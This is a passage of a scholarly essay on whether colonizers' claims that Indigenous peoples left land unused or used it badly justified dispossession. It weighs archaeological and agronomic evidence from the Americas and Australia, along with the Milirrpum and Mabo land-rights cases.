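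Coulthard puts land at the centre of colonialism, which raises an old objection. Critics accuse Indigenous people of contradicting themselves when they say both that settlers stole the land and that nobody can own the earth. The Australian writer Keith Windschuttle has claimed that Aboriginal people had no concept of property in land when Europeans arrived. The critics conclude that, if this is true, there was nothing for settlers to steal.

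In *Theft Is Property!*, Nichols (2020) replies that colonizers could create property and steal it in the same process, which he calls recursive dispossession. A people lives with its land without dividing it into parcels for sale. Colonial law then declares them owners, but under conditions that let them use their new right only by giving it up. Once they have sold the land, they look in retrospect like the original owners of a commodity that had never existed before.

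The Standing Rock Sioux writer Vine Deloria Jr. described the result in 1969 as a right "only to sell". Marshall's ruling fits this description, since it left Indian nations only one buyer for full title. In 1889 the United States broke up the Great Sioux Reservation and imposed private ownership, which Nichols describes as a way of making the land easier to sell. The government later admitted that it had taken the Black Hills illegally and offered more than $100 million, but the Lakota refused the money and still want the hills back.

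Nichols's theory removes the apparent contradiction, but it doesn't fit every seizure. Colonizers also took cornfields that particular families had long treated as their own, and Nichols says that colonization included theft in the ordinary sense. His theory also needs a reason why turning a people's country into property wronged them. Patricia Monture-Angus, a Mohawk legal scholar whom he quotes, suggests one when she describes Aboriginal sovereignty as a right to be responsible for a territory, which differs from a right to control it.

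On this view, settlers who take a river stop people from doing what they owe to the river. Like Nine's argument, the view starts from duties that existed before the newcomers came, although Nine's are duties to other residents. It could cover the sacred mountain that nobody ever climbed. A farmer who would grow more on the mountain gives its guardians no more reason to abandon it than a richer couple gives parents to hand over their child. People who don't believe that anyone has duties to a mountain could still respect the guardians' belief, but they might respect it less if somebody was starving.

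### Taking land without ruling its holders

Settlers could fence off a valley where a people hunts every winter, build a town there, govern only themselves, and never give the hunters an order except to keep out. The hunters would still choose their own leaders and make their own laws in the rest of their country. The valley would produce ten times as much food as before.

Nothing here corresponds to Renzo's hypnotist, because the hunters still make their own decisions. They also still have institutions they can support in the way Stilz describes. Ypi would condemn the order to keep out, unless the settlers were desperate, because they made it alone and enforce it against people who had no say in it. But she also thinks the hunters were wrong to keep the valley's benefits without anyone else's agreement, so it is unclear why negotiations should begin with the hunters back in possession.

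A second principle could fill the gap. Ypi discusses another of Stilz's arguments, that people may go on living where they have made their lives because removal would wreck their plans. The fence would more directly violate the territorial rights that Ferguson and Veneziani defend. Either principle could defeat the claim of a settler who farms better, but neither is an objection to domination.

Losing land can also lead to domination. Nichols recounts how, after its defeat at Little Bighorn in 1876, the United States Army killed buffalo in large numbers to destroy the economy of the Plains peoples. In 1877 Congress demanded the Black Hills from the Sioux in exchange for rations. People who can no longer feed themselves have to accept terms from whoever can feed them, so a power that takes enough land gains control over the people who held it, even if it never claims to govern them. Higher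 yields may make the domination worse if the hunters end up depending on grain grown in the valley they lost.

The domination view best explains why it is wrong to take land that people live from. A people might lose a valley they cross once every few years and remain as independent as before. Anyone who objects when a better farmer takes that valley needs some reason to think that it belonged to those people, or that he has stopped them from carrying out duties they had there.

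## What the evidence shows about Indigenous land use in the Americas

It is a factual question how much of the Americas Indigenous people used only very lightly, such as a valley they crossed once every few years. Archaeologists, agronomists and ecologists have learned a great deal about this since the 1980s, though they still disagree about some regions.

Colonists claimed that much of the land was unused and that its inhabitants got less from an acre than Europeans would. Some of the colonists' modern critics claim, at the other extreme, that Indigenous people managed nearly the whole continent intensively. Evidence against one of these claims often does not refute the others. For example, a wood where people hunted every winter was in use, even if it gave them little food per acre.

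### Iroquois maize and European wheat

The Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee, were a confederacy of five and later six nations in what is now New York State. Iroquois women did the farming, without ploughs or draught animals. They planted maize by hand in small mounds, often with beans climbing the stalks and squash in between. Adriaen van der Donck, a Dutch colonist who described the region in 1653, complained that Native farmers didn't keep their land tidy and knew nothing of manuring or proper tillage. He also reported that the Dutch bought maize and beans from them by the shipload.

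The agronomist Jane Mt. Pleasant argued in *The Paradox of Plows and Productivity* (2011) that Iroquois farmers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries produced three to five times as much grain per acre as wheat farmers in Europe.

Nobody at the time measured Iroquois maize yields per acre, so the comparison with European wheat relies heavily on modern trials for its maize figures. Between 1993 and 1997, Mt. Pleasant and a colleague grew Tuscarora White, an old Iroquois variety, in hand-built mounds at two sites in central New York. The first site had poor upland soil that Iroquois farmers would probably have avoided, and the maize there yielded 22 to 50 bushels an acre. The second was in the fertile belt where Seneca and Cayuga villages clustered, and it yielded 43 to 76. The researchers concluded that 50 to 75 bushels was realistic for good Iroquois land. If that was three to five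 times the yield of European wheat, the wheat yielded about 15 bushels an acre.

Part of the difference is that maize has a higher potential yield than wheat. Mt. Pleasant attributes much of the rest to the lack of ploughs. Maize needs nitrogen, which soil releases as its organic matter decays. An unploughed soil in central New York with 4 per cent organic matter releases about 90 pounds of nitrogen per acre each year, and rain and rotting stalks add about 25 more. Maize can use roughly half of this total, or 57 pounds, and a harvest of 50 bushels per acre removes about 50 pounds. A farmer could therefore keep harvesting 50 bushels per acre without manure. Ploughing exposes the organic matter to air and destroys the most useful part of it within about ten years.

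Farmers had ploughed both trial fields for generations, so the researchers had to add fertilizer to imitate the older soil. At the better site, they chose an amount meant to match land that could produce at least 50 bushels. The results are therefore good evidence of what Tuscarora White yields on soil that rich, but weaker evidence that Iroquois soil was that rich.

Other estimates are much lower. Nineteenth-century observers recorded maize yields averaging about 19 bushels an acre among Native American farmers without ploughs, and some archaeologists think that only about 10 bushels were left to eat after losses. If European wheat yielded 15 bushels, a maize harvest of 19 was only about a quarter larger. Comparing the 10 bushels with a wheat harvest would be unfair, since Europeans also lost grain to rats and damp. Mt. Pleasant objects that the nineteenth-century Iroquois figures come from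 communities that the United States had confined to small, often poorer tracts, where men had begun to replace the women who knew how to grow maize.

Soldiers' reports provide some independent evidence. In 1779, during the American Revolution, General John Sullivan's army burned towns and fields in Iroquois country and, by his estimate, destroyed 160,000 bushels of corn. Daniel Brodhead, who led a separate attack on the Seneca, wrote to George Washington that he had never seen finer corn, although it stood much thicker than American farmers planted theirs. Armies exaggerate, and these reports don't give reliable yields per acre. But many of the soldiers were farmers, and they would probably not have been so impressed by fields yielding 10 bushels an acre.

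American farmers then took over the land and ploughed it. According to *The Paradox of Plows and Productivity*, maize yields in five counties of western New York fell below 30 bushels an acre within fifty years, and recovered only when farmers adopted practices that offset the damage from ploughing. This tests the colonists' claim better than a comparison with European wheat, because it compares the same crop on roughly the same land. If the trials are roughly accurate, the newcomers had lower yields for decades.

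Many scholars also believed that the Iroquois had to move their villages every 20 to 40 years because their fields wore out. John Hart and Susan Winchell-Sweeney of the New York State Museum tested this by measuring nitrogen isotopes in maize kernels from three villages that predate European contact. Archaeology's *Maize Maintenance* (2024) reports that their results are overturning this belief. The villages did move, but exhausted soil may not have been the reason.

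### Fields and towns hidden by forest

Ridges and ditches can survive for centuries under trees, where they are hard to see from the ground. Archaeologists now map them with lidar, which sends laser pulses down from a drone or aircraft. Some pulses pass between the branches, so a computer can remove the trees from the image and show the shape of the ground.

In May 2023, archaeologists surveyed 330 acres along the Menominee River in Michigan's Upper Peninsula and found dense clusters of raised garden beds, covering far more ground than anyone had realized (McLeester, Ferwerda and colleagues, *Archaeological evidence of intensive indigenous farming in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, USA*, 2025). The region is cold and heavily forested, with a short growing season. Ancestors of the Menominee built the beds, most of them less than a foot high, to grow maize, beans and squash. Dartmouth's *Archaeologists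 Find Intensive Indigenous Farming in Michigan* (2025) dates the system from about the tenth century to 1600. According to Smithsonian Magazine, it is probably the largest preserved archaeological field system in the eastern United States.

The survey doesn't give a yield, and people may not have farmed all the beds at the same time. But it shows that a cold northern forest can be an unreliable sign of how people once used the land. A few seasons of ploughing would flatten ridges this low, so the surviving fields are probably a poor guide to how many there were.

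Patches of dark earth, a black, fertile soil full of charcoal and broken pottery, are found around old settlements in Amazonia. They count against the view, held by many archaeologists for much of the twentieth century, that poor soil had kept the region's population small and scattered. Morgan Schmidt and colleagues (2023) studied how the Kuikuro people of the upper Xingu in Brazil make similar soil today from ash and food waste, and found the same pattern of enrichment at ancient villages nearby. Some researchers think river sediment supplied part of the nutrients at one well-known site, so people may sometimes have chosen good soil as well as made it.

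Lidar has also revealed large settlements in Amazonia. Stéphen Rostain and colleagues (2024) described more than 6,000 earthen platforms in Ecuador's Upano Valley, in settlements linked by straight roads and interspersed with drained fields and terraces. People lived there from about 500 BCE until some time between 300 and 600 CE. In lowland Bolivia, the people of the Casarabe culture built hundreds of large mounds, joined by causeways and canals, between about 500 and 1400 CE. Umberto Lombardo and colleagues (2025) looked for microscopic plant remains in 178 soil samples from the area. They found maize throughout the old fields and ponds, and concluded that farmers had drained the savannah in the wet season and stored water for the dry season, which let them grow maize all year. Samples from the nearby forest had no sign of farming.

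These places were not typical of all of Amazonia, though. Dolores Piperno and colleagues (2021) took soil cores from forest in north-eastern Peru, away from the rivers, and found no evidence that anyone had cleared or farmed it in the past 5,000 years.

### Raising yields without ploughing

Colonists usually looked for fields, fences and cattle. Indigenous people on the north-west coast of North America made beaches and woods more productive in ways that a visitor looking for those things would miss.

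A clam garden is a beach terrace that people made by building a rock wall near the low-tide line. Shell and sediment collected behind the wall, flattening the beach and enlarging the zone where clams grow best. Groesbeck, Rowell and colleagues compared 11 old clam gardens with 10 unwalled beaches on Quadra Island, British Columbia (*Ancient Clam Gardens Increased Shellfish Production*, 2014). The gardens held four times as many butter clams and more than twice as many littlenecks. The researchers also buried young littlenecks in mesh bags on both kinds of beach, and over 160 days those in the gardens grew 1.7 times as fast.

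This comparison assumes that the gardens were once like the beaches without walls. If the builders instead picked the best beaches, the walls explain less of the difference. But *3500 years of shellfish mariculture on the Northwest Coast of North America* (Smith, Lepofsky and colleagues, 2019) reports that people built some gardens on steep, eroding shores where there had been no beach for clams to live in, so all the clams on those terraces are there because people built them.

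The clam garden walls were hard to date because clams burrow and waves move old shells around. Smith and colleagues dated 61 samples from nine gardens and set aside 26 that they couldn't tie to the building or use of a wall. The other 35 show that people have used clam gardens there for about 3,500 years. The two bays they studied have more than 15 kilometres of walls, all close to the low-tide line, so a surveyor sailing past at high tide would have seen an ordinary shore.

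People in the same province also planted forest gardens of fruit and nut trees beside their villages. In *Historical Indigenous Land-Use Explains Plant Functional Trait Diversity*, Armstrong, Miller and colleagues (2021) surveyed 46 plots at four old village sites, some in the gardens and some in the nearby conifer forest. The plots averaged about 12 plant species in the gardens and eight in the forest, according to Hakai Magazine's *Ancient Gardens Persist in British Columbia’s Forests*.

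The choice of species is better evidence of gardening than the number of species. Of the ten species typical of the gardens, eight bear edible fruit or nuts. At two of the villages, hazelnut and Pacific crabapple were growing outside their natural range, which suggests that people brought them there. The gardens were still distinct more than 150 years after people left. People clearly tended these places rather than just picking berries in wild woods, though this evidence doesn't show how much food the gardens produced.

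The Karuk and Yurok peoples of northern California used fire. In *Land management explains major trends in forest structure and composition*, Knight, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked whether climate alone could explain 3,000 years of change in the forest around two small lakes in the Klamath Mountains. They estimated the weight of living trees near each lake from the pollen in its mud, and compared these estimates with charcoal, fire scars on old stumps, and Karuk and Yurok oral history.

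The forest around Fish Lake and Lake Ogaromtoc used to be much thinner. At Fish Lake, the median over most of the record was 128 tonnes of living trees per hectare, compared with more than 250 today. At Lake Ogaromtoc, the median was 104 tonnes, compared with more than 300 by 2008. Fires were also frequent. Between 1700 and 1900, a fire that scarred at least two of the sampled trees typically came every 7 years at Fish Lake and every 12 at Lake Ogaromtoc.

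The best evidence that people set some of the fires comes from a cool, wet period between about 1200 and 1900. If climate had controlled the fires, there should have been less burning, and shade-tolerant trees should have closed the canopy. Instead there was more charcoal, and the forest stayed open. People would have wanted this because, according to the oral histories, burning kept trails clear and helped produce acorns, hazelnuts, berries and basket materials. A Karuk elder, M. McCovey, said of the modern forest, "We never had this much fuel on the ground."

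Knight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily tell whether people or lightning started these fires. Most of the scars date from late summer or later, which fits both tribal burning and lightning fires that spread slowly down from the ridges. They conclude that people were at least partly responsible.

### The dispute about New England's forests

In Cronon's account, villagers in southern New England planted maize in spring, fished and gathered shellfish in summer, and scattered into smaller groups to hunt after the harvest. An English visitor could therefore find a village empty because its people had moved for the season. Daly adds that some women fertilized their fields with fish. Cronon also largely accepted Roger Williams's report that the Indians regularly burned the undergrowth. Cronon argued that this brought up berries and fresh grass, which attracted deer and other game,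 so the hunters had helped to produce the animals they killed.

In 2020, Wyatt Oswald, an environmental scientist at Emerson College, and colleagues challenged the idea that this burning had transformed the region. Undark's *In the Northeast, a Question of Fighting Fire With Fire* (2025) describes the resulting debate.

Small lakes collect pollen and charcoal from the land around them, with the oldest at the bottom. Oswald's team took cores from 21 lakes across southern New England, 13 of which had records going back at least 9,600 years. Charcoal and the pollen of grass and ragweed did not increase as the population grew, as they should have if people had burned and cleared forest on a large scale. Both were high between 10,000 and 8,000 years ago, when the climate was dry and few people lived there, and again after Europeans arrived. Between 1,500 and 500 years ago the Native population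 was large, but there was little charcoal, and the pollen came from closed forest. The team also compared the cores with records from more than 1,800 archaeological sites near the coast, which contain little evidence of farming before European contact.

Critics replied that the method would miss the kind of burning Williams described. Christopher Roos, an environmental archaeologist, pointed out that averaging charcoal records from many lakes picks out changes that happen everywhere at once, such as a drier climate. At least 14 tribal groups lived in the region, and each would have burned different places at different times. Marc Abrams and Gregory Nowacki argued that low, cool fires leave too little charcoal to show up in lake mud. Penn State quotes Abrams as saying that the historical record clearly shows frequent burning over thousands of years.

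Armstrong, Lepofsky and colleagues write in *Re-evaluating “Conservation Implications of Native American Impacts”* that people often burned only the brush under the trees, to make travel and hunting easier. Such fires can leave the canopy closed, so a closed canopy is not evidence that people left the forest alone.

Oswald's team then published each lake's record separately. A few lakes had local peaks in charcoal during the periods of high population, which the team had already suggested might reflect human influence. Oswald told Undark that he agreed with Roos that lake sediments wouldn't reveal localized burning. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. The cores are strong evidence against widespread clearing by fire but weak evidence against frequent light burning near villages and hunting grounds.

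Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the early English descriptions. In *Contextualizing European snapshots of post-contact southern New England*, Oswald's team call these accounts limited and often biased. Some of the writers were advertising the land to investors, and all of them were describing peoples already changed by contact with Europeans. The biogeographer Stephen Tulowiecki found some support for the accounts when he mapped them in 2024. Reports of fire tend to come from places where surveyors recorded oak and pine, which tolerate burning. Oswald thinks the map covers too large an area to reveal much about particular places.

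If Oswald is right, Williams exaggerated when he said that the Indians burned the whole country. That would weaken his claim that they had improved all of it, but it would give little support to Cotton's claim that the land was vacant. Maps from Oswald's own team show people hunting, fishing and gathering plants throughout the coastal region, and people can live from a forest in these ways without changing which trees grow in it.

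Some critics nevertheless accused the team of helping to revive terra nullius, which Oswald denied. One of the paper's graphs wrongly implied that the region's Indigenous people had died out, and the journal corrected it. In *Indigenous Conservation Practices Are Not a Monolith*, a group led by Kelsey Leonard, a Shinnecock scientist, and including Aldern, blamed cultural bias and a failure to consult Indigenous experts. Leonard told Undark that denying Indigenous use of the land helps governments that want to end tribal rights. She had in mind a current case, the federal government's move in 2020 to revoke the reservation of the Mashpee Wampanoag in Massachusetts.

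Her worry is reasonable in a country whose law once rewarded tilling the land. But on Simmons's broader view of use, the Mashpee's claim would be just as strong even if their ancestors had never burned a tree.

### Land that epidemics had emptied

Many settlers did see fields with nobody in them. European diseases often spread from fishermen and traders to Native communities, and then along Native trade routes, so an epidemic could reach a valley years before any settler did.

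Plymouth is the best-known case. Between 1616 and 1619 an epidemic killed most of the people along the coast from southern Maine to Cape Cod. Historians still disagree about what the disease was. When the Pilgrims landed in 1620, they built their town at Patuxet, a Wampanoag village whose inhabitants had cleared the land before nearly all of them died. Smallpox killed many more people in the region in 1633 and 1634.

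An abandoned field in that climate grows over with brush in a few years and with young trees in a few decades. A settler who arrived a generation after an epidemic could honestly report a forest where there had been a farm. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and that the population had fallen by roughly nine-tenths by 1600, which left an area of farmland about the size of France to grow wild. Nobody counted the population at either date, and other estimates vary widely. War, enslavement and hunger contributed to the decline, along with disease.

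The same thing happened much later on the Pacific coast. Armstrong and colleagues studied four villages where people had lived for more than 2,000 years. The residents left around the late 1800s, after smallpox epidemics and as settlement drew them to wage work at forts and canneries.

But epidemics don't explain every abandoned place. The towns of the Upano Valley were empty about nine centuries before Columbus, and the Casarabe culture ended around 1400. Contact also led some Native people to settle or farm more. Daly writes that English demand for wampum pushed Native people into permanent villages near the shells used to make it, and Oswald's team think that people on the coast relied more on farming after Europeans arrived. An English description from the 1630s may therefore understate how many people had once lived in a region and overstate how much they had farmed.

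A field left unused because of disease can still have an owner, just as the farms in an English village struck by plague did not become available to any stranger who arrived. The village of Patuxet had at least one survivor, Tisquantum, whom an English captain had kidnapped before the epidemic. He came home to find the village empty, and later showed the Pilgrims how to plant maize there.

### How far the colonists were wrong about use

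The claim that the land was unused is clearly false across large regions, including New York, the coast of British Columbia, the Klamath Mountains and much of southern New England. Even the researchers most sceptical about burning accept that people lived off New England's woods and shores. The claim may be true of some forests far from any river or village, such as the one that Piperno and colleagues studied in Peru. But most colonists wanted cleared fields, river valleys and harbours, which were the places Indigenous people were most likely to be using.

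The claim that Indigenous use always yielded less per acre is probably false too. It is a universal claim, so one good counterexample is enough, and maize in western New York looks like one. The clam gardens don't count against it directly, because the researchers compared them with unimproved beaches and not with a European fishery. They refute a different belief, that people who didn't plough simply took what nature provided. (These comparisons count food per acre, and a colonist who counted timber or profit could get another answer.)

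But hunting land supported far fewer people than farmland. Cronon estimated that the farming peoples of southern New England lived at a density of about 287 people per hundred square miles, or roughly 220 acres per person, and the hunting peoples of Maine at about 41, or roughly 1,560 acres per person. England, with about eight acres per person, got far more food from each acre than the hunters did, even allowing for Maine's poorer soil and shorter summers. Colonists who compared a wheat field with such a hunting ground, and counted only food, were right that the field produced more.

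The difference between Maine and the south is also evidence against the claim that Indigenous people used land equally intensively everywhere. The Casarabe people farmed the savannah intensively and apparently left the forest beside it unfarmed. The Iroquois grew maize in large fields, while most peoples of the north-west coast had no comparable field crops and relied on fish, clams and fruit. These differences don't show that some peoples were more skilled than others, since those with good salmon rivers had little reason to farm.

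A defender of the Iroquois against the better-use argument can therefore dispute the colonists' figures, but a defender of the hunters of Maine has to accept that an acre there fed fewer people than an acre in England, and argue that this gave the English no right to the land.

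## Australia's dispute over Aboriginal farming

British colonists described the Aboriginal people of Australia as wanderers who planted nothing, and for a long time many of the colonists' critics accepted this description. In *Dark Emu* (2014), the writer Bruce Pascoe argued that it was wrong and that Aboriginal people had farmed. The book became a bestseller and started a long public argument, mostly about what Aboriginal people grew and built. The argument also raises the question of what someone concedes by using proof of farming to defend a people's claim to their land.

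### The case for farming

Pascoe worked mainly from the journals of explorers and early settlers. *Decolonising agriculture*, an extract from the book, lists what he found there: people building dams and wells, planting and irrigating, harvesting seed, and storing the surplus in houses, sheds or vessels. He thought these people could not be hunter-gatherers, whom he defined as nomads who use no agricultural methods and build no permanent dwellings.

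One of his stories comes from the Murray River, where Peter Beveridge and James Kirby drove a thousand cattle into the country of the Wati Wati in 1843. They found large weirs throughout the river system. Kirby watched a man fishing at one of them with a noose tied to a bent stick. When a fish swam through the gap in the weir, the stick sprang up and threw it over the man's head, and he reached back, unhooked it and reset the noose. Kirby wrote that this confirmed what he had heard about the laziness of the blacks. (He would probably have admired the device if an Englishman had been sitting beside it.)

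The evidence for grain is more doubtful. UTS's *Dark Emu, Indigenous agriculture and colonisation* (2019) quotes a talk in which Pascoe said that the explorer Thomas Mitchell rode through nine miles of harvested grain. Mitchell's journal of his 1846 expedition does describe heaps of grass that people had pulled for the seed, lying along his path for many miles. But the nine miles were of the same grass still standing, as high as his saddle-girths. The heaps are good evidence of a large harvest, but they don't show that anybody had sown the grass.

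Pascoe went further in University of Melbourne Magazine, where he wrote that Aboriginal people domesticated this grain and invented bread 15,000 years before anyone else. Australian grindstones are very old, but grinding wild seed does not domesticate it, and people can make bread without farming. In 2018 archaeologists reported breadcrumbs about 14,000 years old from a site in Jordan, where hunter-gatherers had baked the bread about 4,000 years before farming began there.

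Pascoe's argument about sheep is better. He reports that they ate Victoria's yam pastures to the ground and compacted the light soil, so farmers saw productivity fall within a few years. If he is right, the newcomers used those pastures worse than the people they displaced, whether or not anybody had planted the yams.

### Sutton and Walshe's reply

The anthropologist Peter Sutton and the archaeologist Keryn Walshe replied in *Farmers or Hunter-Gatherers?* (2021). They objected first to Pascoe's handling of his sources. They call *Dark Emu* "littered with unsourced material" and say it exaggerates old accounts and ignores evidence against its thesis, in a passage quoted in John Anderson's piece of the same title. The nine miles of grain are a fairly mild example of the problem.

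Sutton and Walshe described Aboriginal people as highly skilled hunters, fishers and gatherers. Some groups built solid huts, stored food or put the tops of yams back in the ground to regrow, and Sutton called such people "hunter-gatherers-plus". In his account, people looked after their food supply partly by holding ceremonies at particular places to make a plant or animal species increase. He also pointed out that the people of Cape York, in the far north, knew about the gardens of their neighbours in the Torres Strait but did not take up gardening. He saw this as a preference for their own way of life. Calling it backwardness, as a colonist might have, assumes that everyone who understands gardening ought to garden.

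They also accused Pascoe of ranking farming above hunting and gathering, as Europeans had done in the nineteenth century. His wording partly supports the charge. In the extract, he contrasts the economy he found in the journals with a "primitive hunter-gatherer lifestyle" and with people wandering from plant to plant in "hapless opportunism". He could reply that he was describing the colonists' view of hunters, not his own. But he also treats dams, stores and permanent houses as evidence that people were not hunter-gatherers, and many hunter-gatherers had them, including peoples of North America's north-west coast.

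Not all critics of the farming thesis are hostile to Aboriginal claims. Australian Book Review's *Farmers or Hunter-gatherers?* reports that the Aboriginal academics Hannah McGlade and Victoria Grieve-Williams welcomed Sutton and Walshe's book and rejected the idea that their ancestors were farmers. In The Conversation's *How the Dark Emu debate limits representation of Aboriginal people in Australia*, a writer of Aboriginal descent objects to the terms of the debate, in which Sutton and Walshe try to settle, in English and with foreign concepts, whether "farmer" or "hunter-gatherer" fits the writer's ancestors.

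### Fire, eels and grindstones

In *The Biggest Estate on Earth* (2011), the historian Bill Gammage argued that Aboriginal people managed the whole continent, largely with fire. He thought they burned in patterns that kept fresh grass next to forest, which drew kangaroos to feed where hunters could approach under cover. His evidence included early colonial paintings and the descriptions of many settlers who compared the country to a gentleman's park. Gammage held that Aboriginal people farmed in 1788 but were not farmers, because he considered farming an activity and being a farmer a way of life.

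Later research supports part of this. Michela Mariani and colleagues reported in 2024 that shrubs covered about 30 per cent of the land in south-eastern Australia between 12,000 and 6,000 years ago, and about 15 per cent over the next 5,000 years, as the Aboriginal population grew. Since colonization the figure has risen to about 35 per cent. They compared these changes with records of climate and fire, and concluded that Aboriginal burning had thinned the shrubs. But a regional average cannot show that people planned each clearing, and south-eastern Australia is a small part of the continent Gammage described.

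The best evidence of building comes from Budj Bim, in south-western Victoria, where the Gunditjmara people cut channels through an old lava flow and built weirs and ponds to trap and hold eels. Ian McNiven and colleagues excavated one of the traps and reported in 2012 that people had first cut its channel about 6,600 years ago. Its stone walls date from the past 600 to 800 years. UNESCO put Budj Bim on the World Heritage List in 2019 and described it as aquaculture. But the eels spawn far away in the Coral Sea, so the Gunditjmara could keep them but not breed them. Whether that makes the Gunditjmara farmers depends on how one defines farming, but a colonist who called the place unused would have been wrong either way.

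In 2021 Michael Westaway and colleagues, working with the Mithaka people, described large sandstone quarries in the dry Channel Country of south-west Queensland, where people had dug out stone for grinding seed. The quarries suggest that people processed seed, and probably traded grindstones, on a considerable scale. Like Mitchell's heaps of grass, they don't show whether anyone planted the seed.

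Pascoe therefore seems right that colonists overlooked a great deal of building, harvesting and land management, but Sutton and Walshe are probably right that most of it was not agriculture in the usual sense.

### What proof of farming concedes

If farming gives title to land, people who sowed grass along a river owned their country, but desert people who lived on wild plants and game did not. Anyone who defends Aboriginal ownership by arguing that Aboriginal people farmed has accepted the colonists' test and disputes only its result.

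Pascoe comes close to this when he writes that in denying the Aboriginal economy, settlers "were denying the right of the people to their land". That is a plausible account of how settlers reasoned, but if a people's right to land did depend on their economy, the desert people would have no argument against a settler who described their economy accurately.

Pascoe's defenders can reply that correcting a false claim that someone failed a test does not mean accepting the test. If an official turns a man away from the polls by lying that he cannot read, the man has good reason to prove that he can, even if he doesn't agree that only readers should vote. Likewise, someone can show that the Wati Wati built weirs because it is true, and because Kirby's readers came away with a false and insulting idea of them.

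This reply is correct, but the man's proof doesn't help his neighbour who really can't read unless he also says that reading shouldn't matter. Similarly, a factual defence of Aboriginal title also has to say that title shouldn't depend on farming. Ian Rintoul makes a similar point from the political left in *The Dark Emu debate*, arguing that respect for the sophistication of Indigenous societies does not depend on pretending that they were agricultural.

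Pascoe's evidence contains a better basis for the Wati Wati's claim than the fish weirs, one that doesn't depend on whether weirs count as agriculture. When Beveridge and Kirby arrived, men on the river waved green boughs and shouted "cum-a-thunga" until they were nearly hoarse. Beveridge recorded that the two settlers guessed this meant they were welcome to the land. Pascoe compared the words with a phrase that a colonial official had written down, and thinks they probably meant "get up and go away". If so, the Wati Wati had claimed the place and told the newcomers to leave, and Ferguson and Veneziani think a recognizable claim of this kind can be enough for ownership.

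Some British officials also used a test that did not mention farming. The royal Letters Patent of 1836 for South Australia, quoted in Brett's *Reinventing Waste Land as a Colonial Legal Fiction*, protected Aboriginal people's rights to land they "actually occupied or enjoyed". The colonists' instructions required them to obtain such land by cession before selling it. In neighbouring Victoria, settlers mostly took land for sheep and cattle. Brett thinks they failed Locke's test themselves because they did not plough. This is slightly too strong, since Locke counted pasturage as an improvement, but turning sheep loose on existing grass improves it very little.

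### Milirrpum and Mabo

Australian courts eventually had to decide what Indigenous title to land depended on. In 1968 the Yolngu people of the Gove Peninsula, in the far north, sued the mining company Nabalco and the Australian government over a bauxite mine on their land. Justice Richard Blackburn decided the case, *Milirrpum v Nabalco*, in 1971.

Blackburn's judgment states the better-use argument unusually plainly. In a passage quoted in Lavery's *'Not Purely of Law'*, he described a principle behind colonization: the earth was open to human industry, and "the more advanced peoples were therefore justified in dispossessing, if necessary, the less advanced". Blackburn took the principle from the American jurist James Kent, who had drawn on Vattel. Kent had defended the farmer's claim against the hunter's in 1828, but Lavery found that Kent removed the defence from his next edition, after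 the Supreme Court had ruled on the rights of the Cherokee, and wrote of "loose opinions" instead. A newspaper article of the time, reproduced on the website Mabo Native Title, said that nations had long accepted Blackburn's principle, "at least among victorious ones".

Lavery thinks the judgment rests largely on this principle, but the Yolngu lost on narrower grounds. Neate (2021) explains in *50 years after the Gove land rights judgment* that Blackburn was not satisfied that their clans had held the same links to the same land in 1788. Blackburn also ruled that Australian law had never recognized communal native title, and that the Yolngu's relationship to their land was not a property relationship anyway. He accepted that they had a "subtle and elaborate" system of law, but he thought property generally implied rights to use a thing, to exclude others from it and to sell it. The clans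 said that they could not sell their land, and Blackburn found it easier to say that the clan belonged to the land than that the land belonged to the clan.

Proof of farming would therefore have done little for the Yolngu, because Blackburn held that the kind of title they sought did not exist. He privately encouraged the government to change the law. The Yolngu received rights to their land in 1978, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Gove Land Rights Case*, but the mine went ahead.

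The next major case came from the Meriam of the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, who undoubtedly gardened. Families held plots with known boundaries, and men won prestige by growing enormous yams. In 1882 a visiting official reported that the Meriam refused to sell land at any price. Eddie Mabo and other islanders sued Queensland, which argued that the Crown had come to own all their land when it annexed the islands in 1879.

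In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the Meriam islanders could have won by showing that they met the colonists' standard, but Justice Gerard Brennan's leading judgment in the High Court of Australia did not rest their title on their gardening. Brennan doubted that Vattel's argument that Europeans could claim uncultivated land would have covered the islands, even if one accepted it, since the Meriam were "devoted gardeners". He wrote that the court could either ask whether the Meriam ranked higher in social organization than mainland Aboriginal people, or overrule the cases that made such rankings matter. He chose to overrule them, having already said that differences between the Meriam and other peoples could not justify giving them different entitlements to their traditional lands.

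Six of the seven judges agreed that native title could survive annexation. Brennan held that it comes from a people's own traditional laws and customs, which also determine what it includes. He rejected the idea that people who could not sell their land did not own it. If a community effectively asserted that only its members could occupy a place, he considered its interest proprietary, because the place had no other owner. He called the old theory that Indigenous people had no such interest "false in fact and unacceptable in our society", so he thought it failed on both its facts and its principle. He refused to rank peoples on principle, since he would not have used the ranking even if it had favoured the Meriam.

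Later cases confirmed that native title did not depend on farming. In 2002 the Federal Court recognized that the Martu, a hunting and gathering people of the Western Desert, held native title over an area slightly larger than England.

Aboriginal peoples can still lose under the new test. Brennan held that governments could still extinguish native title if they clearly intended to. He also held that it ends when a people no longer really acknowledges its traditional laws and customs, even if colonization caused the break. The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies along the Murray, lost their claim in 1998 because the trial judge found that their ancestors had stopped living by those traditions in the nineteenth century. The High Court upheld the decision in 2002. The evidence included an 1881 petition in which 42 Aboriginal people explained that settlers' sheep had taken over their hunting grounds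 and asked the governor for land to farm. The judge treated their request as a sign that they had given up their traditional way of life.

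## Peoples who farmed as colonizers demanded and still lost their land

The Yorta Yorta's ancestors had only asked for land to farm. Other peoples did much more of what colonizers wanted. They ploughed, built mills and sold their surplus in colonial towns, but still lost their land.

These peoples' losses are evidence about colonizers' motives. If colonizers took land because its holders used it badly, they should have left good farmers alone. A colonizer who sincerely held the no-owner principle should have left such farmers their fields, and one who held the need principle should have left them enough land to live on. Under the better-user principle, they could keep their land only if the colonizers would farm it no better.

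### The Cherokee

Cherokee women had grown corn for centuries. After independence, the United States encouraged Cherokee men to start farming with ploughs, as part of a program to turn the Indians of the Southeast into settled farmers.

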